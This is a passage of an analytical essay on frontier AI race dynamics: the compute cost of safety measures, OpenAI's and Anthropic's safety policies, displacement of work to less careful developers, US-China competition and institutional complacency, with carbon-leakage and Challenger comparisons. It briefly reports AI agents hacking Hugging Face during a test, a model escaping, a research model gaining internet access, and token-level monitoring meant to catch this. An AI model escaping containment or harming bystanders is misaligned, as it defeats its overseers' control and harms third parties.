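Jensen and colleagues explain how this could happen using a variant of the model in which the careful developer expects a disaster to be worse than its rival does. If the careful developer gets a subsidy, it gains an advantage, so its rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for this by spending more on safety. If the reckless developer gets the subsidy instead, it is under less pressure and may spend more on safety, while the careful one is less willing to cut corners in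 response.

A big enough subsidy avoids the problem. Once the rivals can't compete, the subsidized developer can win easily and spend freely on safety, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. This assumes that developers want to win but gain nothing from performing better than winning requires. Jensen and colleagues also checked their claims by computer for many combinations of values but didn't prove them, so there may be exceptions. Still, donors and investors who back a developer because it is slightly more responsible than the others might lead the others to take more risk.

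### What safety costs today

The best recent figure for the extra compute a safety measure requires at a leading company comes from OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company introduced monitoring that examines a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute required, so if it covered everything a company did with a fixed supply of chips, ten months of work would take twelve. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most capable models.

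The extra compute that a safety measure needs can fall quickly. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block requests for help with dangerous weapons, added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model. In January 2026, it reported that a new version added only about 1%.

Some alignment work has a negative tax. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger but lacked this training. Following instructions makes a system more useful, so any company would want such training even if it did not care about safety.

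These figures probably understate the tax that matters most, because companies measure the cost of safeguards they build and seldom build the ones that look too expensive. The figures also cover only current systems. Nobody knows what it would cost to align a much more capable one, because nobody has yet shown how to do it.

The delay that safety work causes can also be a bigger burden than the compute it uses. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for about two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned training runs on hold for longer. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had slowed down to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "incurred great cost" in making the changes.

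This episode is partly evidence against the mechanism, since OpenAI accepted a large cost while its rivals carried on. Competition also doesn't clearly explain why the safeguard was missing earlier. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running the monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. A company may skip a safeguard because it fears its rivals or because it sees no danger, and outsiders can't tell which. But OpenAI slowed down only after a public failure, when carrying on as before might have hurt it more. By late November, it was asking for shared rules. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

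### Competition in the companies' own rules

Two leading companies account for this problem in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a model must have once it reaches certain dangerous capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

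The clause allows an adjustment only if OpenAI first rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, assesses that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective."

Under the last condition, OpenAI would not drop below the careless rival's standard, but it could still move most of the way toward it. A rival's release may make the third condition easier to meet, because one more system with weak safeguards adds less risk if anyone can already use a dangerous system with none. Several companies could each make this argument in turn. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fit the systems the company was building.

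Anthropic's change went further. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy set out the protections needed at each level of capability to keep risk acceptable. The policy also committed the company to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that policy on February 24. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

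Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and more careful companies could no longer contribute to safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry recommendations.

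In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes promises that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic also promises that if a competitor has a much better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

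These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. The policy resembles the leader's behavior in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. It also resembles the strategy in the experiment of starting with Safe and then copying the rival. Such a policy works well if everyone begins carefully and can see what the others are doing, so it depends heavily on inspections.

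The policies are good evidence that these companies doubt they can bear a large alignment tax alone, but weaker evidence that competition has already made AI less safe. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen," and a company that just wanted fewer constraints could also cite competition as its reason. Anthropic could also be right that pausing alone would make the world less safe, as happened in the example where the leader insisted on complete safety.

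### When one safety measure displaces another

Trade-offs can also arise inside a single company. If management gives the safety department a fixed amount of compute and staff time, more monitoring leaves less for alignment research, even without a rival.

Anthropic has described a small case of this. Its original policy required a full round of safety evaluations every three months. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

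A fixed budget is a bigger problem when two safety measures both have to work than when either one is enough. Suppose a company can fund both measures halfway, giving each a 40% chance of working, or fund one fully, giving it a 70% chance and the other a 10% chance. Suppose also that once the company has divided the money, the measures succeed or fail independently. If both have to work, splitting the money gives a 16% chance of success and concentrating it gives 7%. If either is enough, splitting gives 64% and concentrating gives 73%.

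Companies with large safety budgets would probably do more of both kinds of work, so a comparison between companies could easily miss this trade-off. Because of the trade-off, rules that require a specific measure, such as an audit, may achieve less than they seem to unless they also require the company to maintain its other safety work.

### Safety that sells

Safety and competition may conflict less when customers demand safe products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe, so a developer can't gain much by neglecting safety. AI agents may be similar, since a business will not give an agent access to its accounts if the agent might empty them. In the model, when θ is low enough, developers keep investing in safety even when they are closely matched.

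But customers mostly pay for safety that protects them and that they can recognize. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, they harmed a bystander during a test, before the company had sold anything. A customer comparing finished products would have had little reason to ask how well OpenAI monitored its training. The market reward for preventing such dangers is weaker, and may come only after an incident becomes public.

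Reducing the overhead of safety methods weakens the mechanism more directly. The extra compute needed to run Anthropic's filters fell from 24% to 1%, which removed most of a rival's reason to go without such filters. Research of this kind therefore helps developers who would like to be careful but fear losing, even if some overhead remains. In the two-team example, the leader could adopt complete safety and stay ahead once doing so set it back by slightly less than its lead of 0.6. A company a week ahead of its rivals could lose its lead because of a 20% overhead that might be trivial for a company a year ahead.

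### Signs that cost is driving the race

The most direct evidence would be internal records showing that a company had a tested safeguard ready, believed the danger was serious, and left the safeguard out because a rival was about to release something. All three parts matter, because a company that did not believe in the danger would have skipped the safeguard even without competition. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any adjustment publicly should make at least one kind of case visible, if OpenAI keeps the promise when it rewrites its framework.

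Researchers could also compare safeguards that give similar protection at different costs. If cost is the obstacle, companies should adopt the cheaper ones sooner, especially when the race is close. Researchers could also study how companies respond to a rule that binds all of them. If companies quickly adopted an expensive safeguard they had long said they wanted, fear of rivals had probably been holding them back. If they resisted the rule even though it also bound their rivals, they may have thought the safeguard was not worth the money.

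To show the trade-off itself, researchers would need to know what happened after one company took on the burden of safety measures alone. If the mechanism is right, its rivals should gain ground, and then some of them, or the company itself, should cut back on safety. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a possible case to study, though the incidents that led to them also frightened its rivals.

A laboratory experiment could separate the causes more clearly. Researchers could rerun the race game with an Unsafe move worth 1.1 steps for some pairs and 2 steps for others, and have some participants play alone toward a fixed target. If people with a rival chose Unsafe more often only when it was much faster, the speed lost by playing safe would explain their behavior. If they chose it just as often when it was barely faster, reducing that loss would do little to make the race safer.

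## Whether slowing careful developers moves the work to less careful ones

When a careful developer slows down, some of its engineers, customers and investors may move to a competitor that takes fewer precautions, and that competitor may then do part of the work the careful developer gave up. *Displacement* is the share of restricted activity that moves to actors outside the restriction. If displacement is large enough, restraint among careful developers makes a catastrophe more likely, because it leaves the most capable systems to people who are less likely to use a good safety method.

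The break-even point depends on how dangerous each developer's work is. Every unit of work the careful developer gives up removes that developer's risk per unit. It also adds the other developer's risk per unit, multiplied by the displacement. A slowdown therefore backfires if

displacement > (careful developer's risk per unit of work) / (other developer's risk per unit of work)

If the other developer is three times as risky per unit of work, the threshold is one third. Suppose the careful developer gives up 30 units of work that would each have added 0.1 percentage points of risk. This avoids 3 points of risk. If the other developer takes on 10 of those units at 0.3 points each, those units add 3 points and total risk stays the same. The table shows how much of the intended risk reduction remains in other cases. A negative figure means total risk rises.

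| Other developer's relative risk | Break-even displacement | Benefit left if 20% moves | Benefit left if 50% moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 times | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| 3 times | 33% | 40% | −50% |
| 10 times | 10% | −100% | −400% |

The rule assumes that neither developer's risk per unit changes. Suppose the careful developer had planned 100 units and uses the extra time to cut the risk of the remaining 70 from 0.1 to 0.07 points each. Its total risk then falls by 5.1 points instead of 3, and the threshold rises from 33% to 57%. If, in the original example, the other developer was already doing 50 units and its risk per unit rises by 10% across all of its work, the threshold falls to about 15%. If it takes more care because a strong rival has dropped back, the threshold rises.

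Work that moves to another developer may also be harmless for a while. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms and a safety threshold, the danger depends only on the more advanced firm. A developer far behind can take over some of the leader's work without adding to the danger until it passes the point the leader would have reached without slowing down. A country or company with a long lead can therefore slow down for a time at little risk, and much of the dispute about China is over how long it could do so.

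### Amodei, Sacks and the November plan

In an interview with ChinaTalk shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Amodei agreed with critics of American AI legislation who had argued that if the United States slowed itself down, "China will just jump ahead and beat us." He called this argument "absolutely correct." He said that one law can bind every American developer, but nothing comparable binds both the United States and China. He wanted export controls on chips to widen the American lead, and suggested that with a two-year lead, the country could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead.

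Amodei still holds much of this view. In the second of his 2026 essays, he opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. Officials have used the argument more broadly. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the September calls by saying that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

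For people who hold this view, the risk ratio includes more than accidents. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would also bring a serious risk of authoritarian control might consider the displaced work ten times as harmful, which puts the threshold at 10%. The threshold would be near 100% for someone who thinks the main danger is an uncontrollable AI system, and that Chinese and American developers are about equally likely to build one. Two people could therefore agree about how much work would move and still disagree about whether to slow down.

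The legislation Amodei outlined in November 2026 has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing the frontier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes most of the details. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or organizations they license would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the access employees have. The government could use a defined administrative process to block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

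Under the speed limit, a company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent a sequence in which each AI system builds the next without any human understanding the result.

Sacks attacked the plan as "regulatory capture," meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that the measures are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb." He wrote that the approach "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models." *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had already said in September that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies.

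Whether Sacks's criticism implies that work would move to less careful developers depends on whom the law would cover. If it covered small developers and they could not afford to comply, their work would move to the large companies, which the law would regulate. If it left them out, work might move toward them, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. The provisions Lifland quotes apply to frontier models and frontier companies, so most custom models would probably avoid the costs Sacks describes. On liability, Amodei's position is closer to Sacks's than the dispute suggests. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, although Amodei thinks liability alone is not enough.

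### Whether a US slowdown also slows China

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works and whose scenario Gan used, disputes the assumption that China's speed is independent of America's. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a US slowdown "would also slow down China." Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and may steal algorithms or whole models. If American models were less capable, Chinese companies would have less to distill or steal.

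Displacement in the break-even rule could then be negative. Suppose a Chinese developer gets 40% of its progress from American work and the rest from its own. If American progress halves, the Chinese developer slows by 20%, unless it does more of its own research in response. But this slowing effect can last only while the Americans are ahead. As the gap closes, there is less to copy, and a Chinese developer that reaches the frontier can keep going at its own speed.

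How much China depends on copying is uncertain. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account includes a figure. The official had a reason to stress copying and the other two had a reason to play it down, so the truth may lie somewhere in between.

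Even this group, which favors slowing down for a long time, accepts that a slowdown that bound only American companies would eventually fail because of displacement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an international deal. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" and try to slow China by other means.

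Amodei's aims also seem to require more time than his waiting period would provide. In his September essay, he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time for alignment. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every improvement in a model, would add about two months before AI fully automates AI research and about 3.5 to 5 months before AI can do nearly all white-collar work. These are medians of wide ranges from the group's own forecasting model. The government's blocking power, or a longer waiting period, could add more time.

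Amodei's approach may make a deal with China harder to reach. His September plan ends with global coordination, but he also wants to preserve the American lead and tighten controls on chips. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten severe limits on trade. Qi, writing in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that Chinese experts think Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate share the aim of containing China. A state newspaper would probably report this opinion whatever the country's leaders thought privately, but it shows how easily they could present an American slowdown as hostile. The two governments have at least begun to cooperate, and Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for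 reporting AI incidents.

### How much of its lead the United States can spend

Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought in October 2026, argues that the United States can slow AI research without losing its lead over China because its real advantage is in computing power. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. When both companies have equally capable AI, this makes the American company's research perhaps 1.9 times as fast, because doubling the number of experiments does not double the rate of discovery.

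By this estimate, an American company that had lost its lead could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its compute, and use the rest for safety, security or customers. Parrack also points out that the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers as China even if the two countries' systems were equally good. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

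The advantage would be smaller if China pooled its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed. Parrack considers both objections. Parrack's case is also in some tension with the argument about copying, because Parrack wants American companies to use a slowdown to protect their models and algorithms against spies. Better security would preserve the lead they had when the slowdown began, but it would also leave China less to copy, so slowing American companies would do less to slow China.

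Parrack also suggests that a slowdown might delay a developer very little. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A steadier company might have avoided some of these setbacks and ended up just as far ahead. This is plausible for modest limits, but it cannot be true of a slowdown long enough to give safety research several extra years.

Ordinary safety rules burden developers far less than a speed limit would. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander examined the laws under discussion in 2025, which required companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He guessed that the tests might cost a company $25 million, while training a leading model would soon cost at least $25 billion. People at AI companies told him that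 delay and complexity would raise that cost about tenfold, to 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits.

If America could train a model ten times as large as China's best, an extra cost of 2% would reduce this to about 9.8 times. Alexander compared this with selling China more advanced chips, which one think tank projected could reduce America's compute advantage from 10–30 times to about 2 times. He concluded that safety rules would have too little effect to decide the race, and that it was unclear whether they would help or hurt America, since they would also make it harder to steal American models or smuggle chips.

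Alexander's estimate does not cover the November plan. A waiting period adds little to the cost of training but delays the use of the trained model, and he expected that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially might come later. The delay has to be compared with the American lead, which Alexander put at one to two years in compute and Parrack puts at only a few months in research. If Parrack is right and China did not slow down at all, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up most of the research lead, and the United States would have to rely on its compute to stay ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, including three bills on chips.

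### One company slows while its rivals race

Gan uses the model of three racing companies to examine how one US company's restraint affects the others. Each company puts 50% of its compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. One company then cuts its research share to a fixed level, and the other two choose theirs in response. The table shows the results.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company slows | Risk if a rule binds all three | Share of the rule's benefit |
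|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one company slows almost to zero, its rivals slow too, from 50% to 35%, so displacement is negative. The industry still gets only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring, mainly because two of the three companies are still racing. By Gan's formulas, the risk would have been about 61% if the rivals had stayed at 50%, so their slowing removed another 4 percentage points.

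The rivals do not always slow down. When one company drops back a little, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize for commercial leadership. Its odds move closer to even, where a head start changes them most, so speed becomes more valuable. It also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages caution. For a small amount of restraint, Gan finds that rivals speed up if

prize / value each surviving company keeps < N × (N − 2)

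where N is the number of companies. With three companies, rivals speed up if the prize is worth less than three times what each company keeps whether or not it wins. With four, they speed up if it is worth less than eight times as much. With two, the remaining rival always slows. Gan's baseline ratio is exactly 3, so slight restraint has no effect on rivals there, although larger restraint makes them slow. A crowded industry in which the losers still do well is therefore the most likely to offset one company's restraint.

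The model leaves out some of the most obvious ways that work could move to rivals. Each company keeps its own compute and gets no payoff from customers, so the restrained company cannot lose staff, revenue or investors to its rivals. Rivals that gained these could do more research even while putting a smaller share of their compute into it.

Gan's results are also relevant to Sacks's criticism, because the chance of catastrophe falls to 53% when two companies race instead of three. If costly rules drove a third frontier company out of the market, customers might pay higher prices, as critics of regulatory capture fear, but in this model the race would be less dangerous.

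### Who stops first

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why companies like theirs find it hard to stop together.

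Their two firms advance at full speed until each decides to stop for good. Profits work much as in their model with a safety threshold, and the hazard again depends on the more advanced firm. The hazard never falls as the technology advances, but it ends once both firms stop, because the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it.

Suppose each year of a firm's own progress raises its profit by 10%, each year of its rival's progress lowers it by 5%, and the hazard after *t* years of development is *t*% a year. With a binding agreement, the firms would stop after five years, when the 5% growth they get by advancing together no longer exceeds the hazard. The chance of disaster by then would be 12%. Without an agreement, a firm that stops after seven years gains little, because its rival can still raise its own profit by 10% a year at a hazard of 7% and will carry on alone.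 The hazard reaches 10% only after ten years. Each firm will then stop if it sees the other stop, and both do. The chance of disaster by then is 39%.

Displacement therefore depends on how dangerous the rival thinks the technology has become. The same rival that would carry on alone in year seven would stop in year ten. This is a reason not to assume that one company's restraint will always be futile, but it also suggests that rivals will follow only once the danger is large.

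The result requires each firm to see immediately when the other stops. If the news arrives very late, neither firm may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain. Until its rival learns that it has stopped, a firm gives up profit without reducing the hazard, because the rival is still pushing the technology forward. If the news arrives fairly quickly, both firms eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped. They may therefore go somewhat past the point where perfectly informed firms would stop.

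Fudenberg and Koh then consider two reasonable firms that would prefer to stop together immediately, but each suspects that its rival may be reckless and never stop. When trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. When trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. When trust is high, the chance that they race forever is very small, and falls roughly with the square of the odds that a rival is reckless.

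Faster detection can do harm when firms trust each other only moderately. If a firm can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation, so it may wait instead of stopping first. If both firms wait, neither stops. Speeding up detection further solves this problem. Embedded evaluators might make detection fast enough among American companies, whose staff also move between firms and talk to each other. Between the United States and China, both detection and trust are weaker. Through an incident hotline, each government could learn of the other's accidents, but not whether a secret project had stopped.

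### Carbon, chatbots and viruses

Climate economists have studied displacement, which they call *carbon leakage*, for decades. If a carbon price closes a steel mill in Europe, a mill elsewhere may produce more. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. It accounts for dirtier factories abroad, so it corresponds to displacement multiplied by the risk ratio. A climate policy raises total emissions only if the rate exceeds 100%.

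Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 310 estimates of carbon leakage, the share of a region's emissions cuts offset by increases elsewhere, from 25 studies, nearly all based on economic models. Without border taxes on carbon, typical estimates ran from 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. Babiker (2005) obtained rates as high as 130% in a model where energy-intensive industries had economies of scale and made interchangeable products, which let production relocate on a large scale. Estimated leakage therefore depends heavily on how easily production can move.

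Studies of actual climate policies disagree about how much leakage they caused. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the European carbon market had caused leakage in manufacturing, though the carbon price was low and many factories received free permits. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol cut their domestic emissions by about 7%, but that the emissions embodied in what they consumed did not fall, because they imported more carbon-intensive goods. This suggests leakage of around 100%, but countries that accepted targets differed from those that did not in many other ways, so the estimate depends on statistical corrections for those differences.

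Frontier AI development, like heavy industry, depends on expensive equipment that is hard to move and, in China's case, hard to buy. Its researchers, algorithms and customers can move much more easily. If a slowdown led careful companies to buy fewer chips, their rivals might also get those chips instead, a possibility that debates about AI often neglect. Climate policy has a similar problem, because when some countries burn less oil, its price falls and other countries burn more. Lifland and colleagues propose requiring companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, which would limit research without releasing many chips to competitors.

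Users can quickly find ways around restrictions on AI. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT, and the company blocked access from Italy for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in Italy and other European countries. The Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose sharply, as did use of the anonymity network Tor.

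Programmers probably found a way back to ChatGPT within days. The size of the initial drop is less certain, because a later version of the study, with more than 36,000 users, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Either way, these programmers wanted to use an existing product and needed only cheap software to reach it. Getting around a country's ban on training frontier models is harder.

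Research on dangerous viruses is a closer comparison, because it also involves scarce experts, national rules and a small risk of a global disaster. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted 10 of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review process for such research.

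People who believe the pause moved dangerous work abroad often cite the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, but the case mainly shows that a restriction can miss similar work in a foreign laboratory, not that it pushes work there. During the pause, the institute's scientists built hybrid bat coronaviruses with American money, which reached them through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. The grant had begun before the pause. In 2016, the NIH accepted EcoHealth's argument that the pause didn't cover the planned experiments, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a hybrid virus grew much better than the original.

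The pause also shows why the risk ratio matters. The Wuhan institute's leading coronavirus researcher said in 2020 that her group did some of its coronavirus work at biosafety level 2, a lower standard than many American scientists considered appropriate. Displaced experiments could therefore have been riskier than the ones the pause stopped. To estimate displacement, somebody would have to count such experiments by country and year and compare funding from other sources before and after October 2014. People on both sides of the displacement question often cite the pause, but the well-known facts about it do not include that count.

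### OpenAI's pauses and Chinese models in American products

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026 while its rivals carried on. The first time was the two-week pause in August described above. The second time, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

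The rivals' public actions do not look like an attempt to exploit the pauses. Between the two pauses, their leaders joined the September calls for slower development. During the second pause, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI joined OpenAI in signing the White House accord, which does not limit the speed of development. VandeHei and Allen report that, later in the fall, Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. At the end of November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to humans.

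This is weak evidence against displacement. Companies say little about how much compute they give to each project, so a rival could have added capability research without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic's delay may have had its own causes, since many of its employees thought its strongest internal models could no longer be released safely. The pauses were also too short to test much, because a company plans large training runs months ahead and cannot hire a rival's staff or install new chips in two weeks. Any response would also be hard to detect because the pauses had so little effect. Lifland estimates that even Anthropic's six-week delay, with other research continuing, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but suspects this is slightly too low.

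Customers can switch faster than laboratories can. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on November 20. The report covers American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies chose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

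Price and quality explain the switch, and American developers were mostly going at full speed, so a slowdown didn't cause it. But the switch shows that a customer who lost access to a new American model would have a ready alternative. According to the report, companies would need years to remove the Chinese models, so customers who left during a temporary slowdown might not come back afterward.

The effect on frontier research would be weaker than the effect on use. A company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own machines pays the developer nothing, so customers who leave American developers for Chinese models finance little Chinese research. The Chinese models are also some months behind the American frontier. A slowdown that moved customers to these models might increase the risk of misuse, because anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, but it might not bring forward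 the first system too capable to control.

### Measuring displacement

To estimate the rate, researchers would need to know how much capability research a careful developer gave up and how much its competitors added as a result. Compute is probably the best unit for measuring both. Embedded evaluators could record how each company divides its chips among research, safety and customers, and an agency could publish the totals after a delay. If one company then paused unexpectedly, researchers could compare how its rivals used their chips over the following months with what they had planned before the pause.

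Anyone measuring whether work moves to less careful developers would have to track people and money as well as compute. A pause that led 50 senior researchers to join a less careful company could matter more than any short-term change in compute. Records of new jobs, investment and large customers' contracts would show such movements, although many employees change companies for reasons unrelated to a pause. A rule that applied in one state or country before others would allow a cleaner comparison, provided companies could not move the restricted work across the border only on paper.

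People could test the argument about China during a long American slowdown. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, their progress should slow soon after America's does, leaving them roughly as far behind as before. If they depend mainly on their own research, they should continue at their old speed and close the gap by about a month for every month of American progress lost. Private test questions would measure the gap more reliably than public benchmarks, which developers can train for.

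The risk ratio also needs to be measured, and it may be harder to estimate than displacement. Evaluators could compare how often different developers' systems escape their test environments or ignore instructions, and how quickly the developers respond. These comparisons would provide little evidence about rare catastrophes or about what a government would do with a powerful system that worked. People who agreed that the displacement rate was 20% could therefore still disagree about whether to slow the careful developer. Somebody who thinks the other developer is twice as dangerous would conclude that slowing the careful one reduces total risk, while somebody who thinks the other is ten times as dangerous would conclude that slowing the careful one increases it.

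## Whether strong institutions become complacent

A careful developer may later succumb to *complacency*, a loss of vigilance that follows a good record or trust in safeguards. Complacency mainly threatens competent institutions, since they are more likely to go years without a disaster and to have safeguards worth trusting. If a working alignment method prevented serious incidents for several years, the people overseeing AI systems might gradually stop checking for problems.

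Strong institutions can become complacent in at least three ways. People may take a record with few incidents as proof of safety. The people running each safeguard may rely on the others. Formal approval may also replace judgment, so that people check whether a system has passed its review and stop asking whether it is dangerous.

The better the oversight, the smaller the loss of vigilance needed to cancel an improvement in alignment. Suppose a company's AI agents attempt something dangerous 100 times a year and overseers catch 99 of the attempts. A better alignment method then halves the number of attempts to 50. If the overseers' catch rate slips from 99% to 98%, one attempt still gets through each year, as before. If it slips to 96%, two get through. Overseers who caught only half the attempts at the start would have to stop catching any to cancel the same improvement.

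### How damage became normal at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had first found gas damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructs how engineers at NASA and at the rockets' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to accept damage to the rocket joints. After each case of damage, they analyzed the cause and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety. The next shuttles returned safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and slightly worse damage then became acceptable too. Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*. By her account, managers mostly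 followed NASA's demanding review procedures, and each review started from the previous one's conclusion. She rejects the common story that they knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the launch schedule.

On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. NASA managers challenged their evidence, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. The discussion had focused on flights with damaged O-rings, one of which had taken place in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights without damage. It found O-ring damage on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every colder launch.

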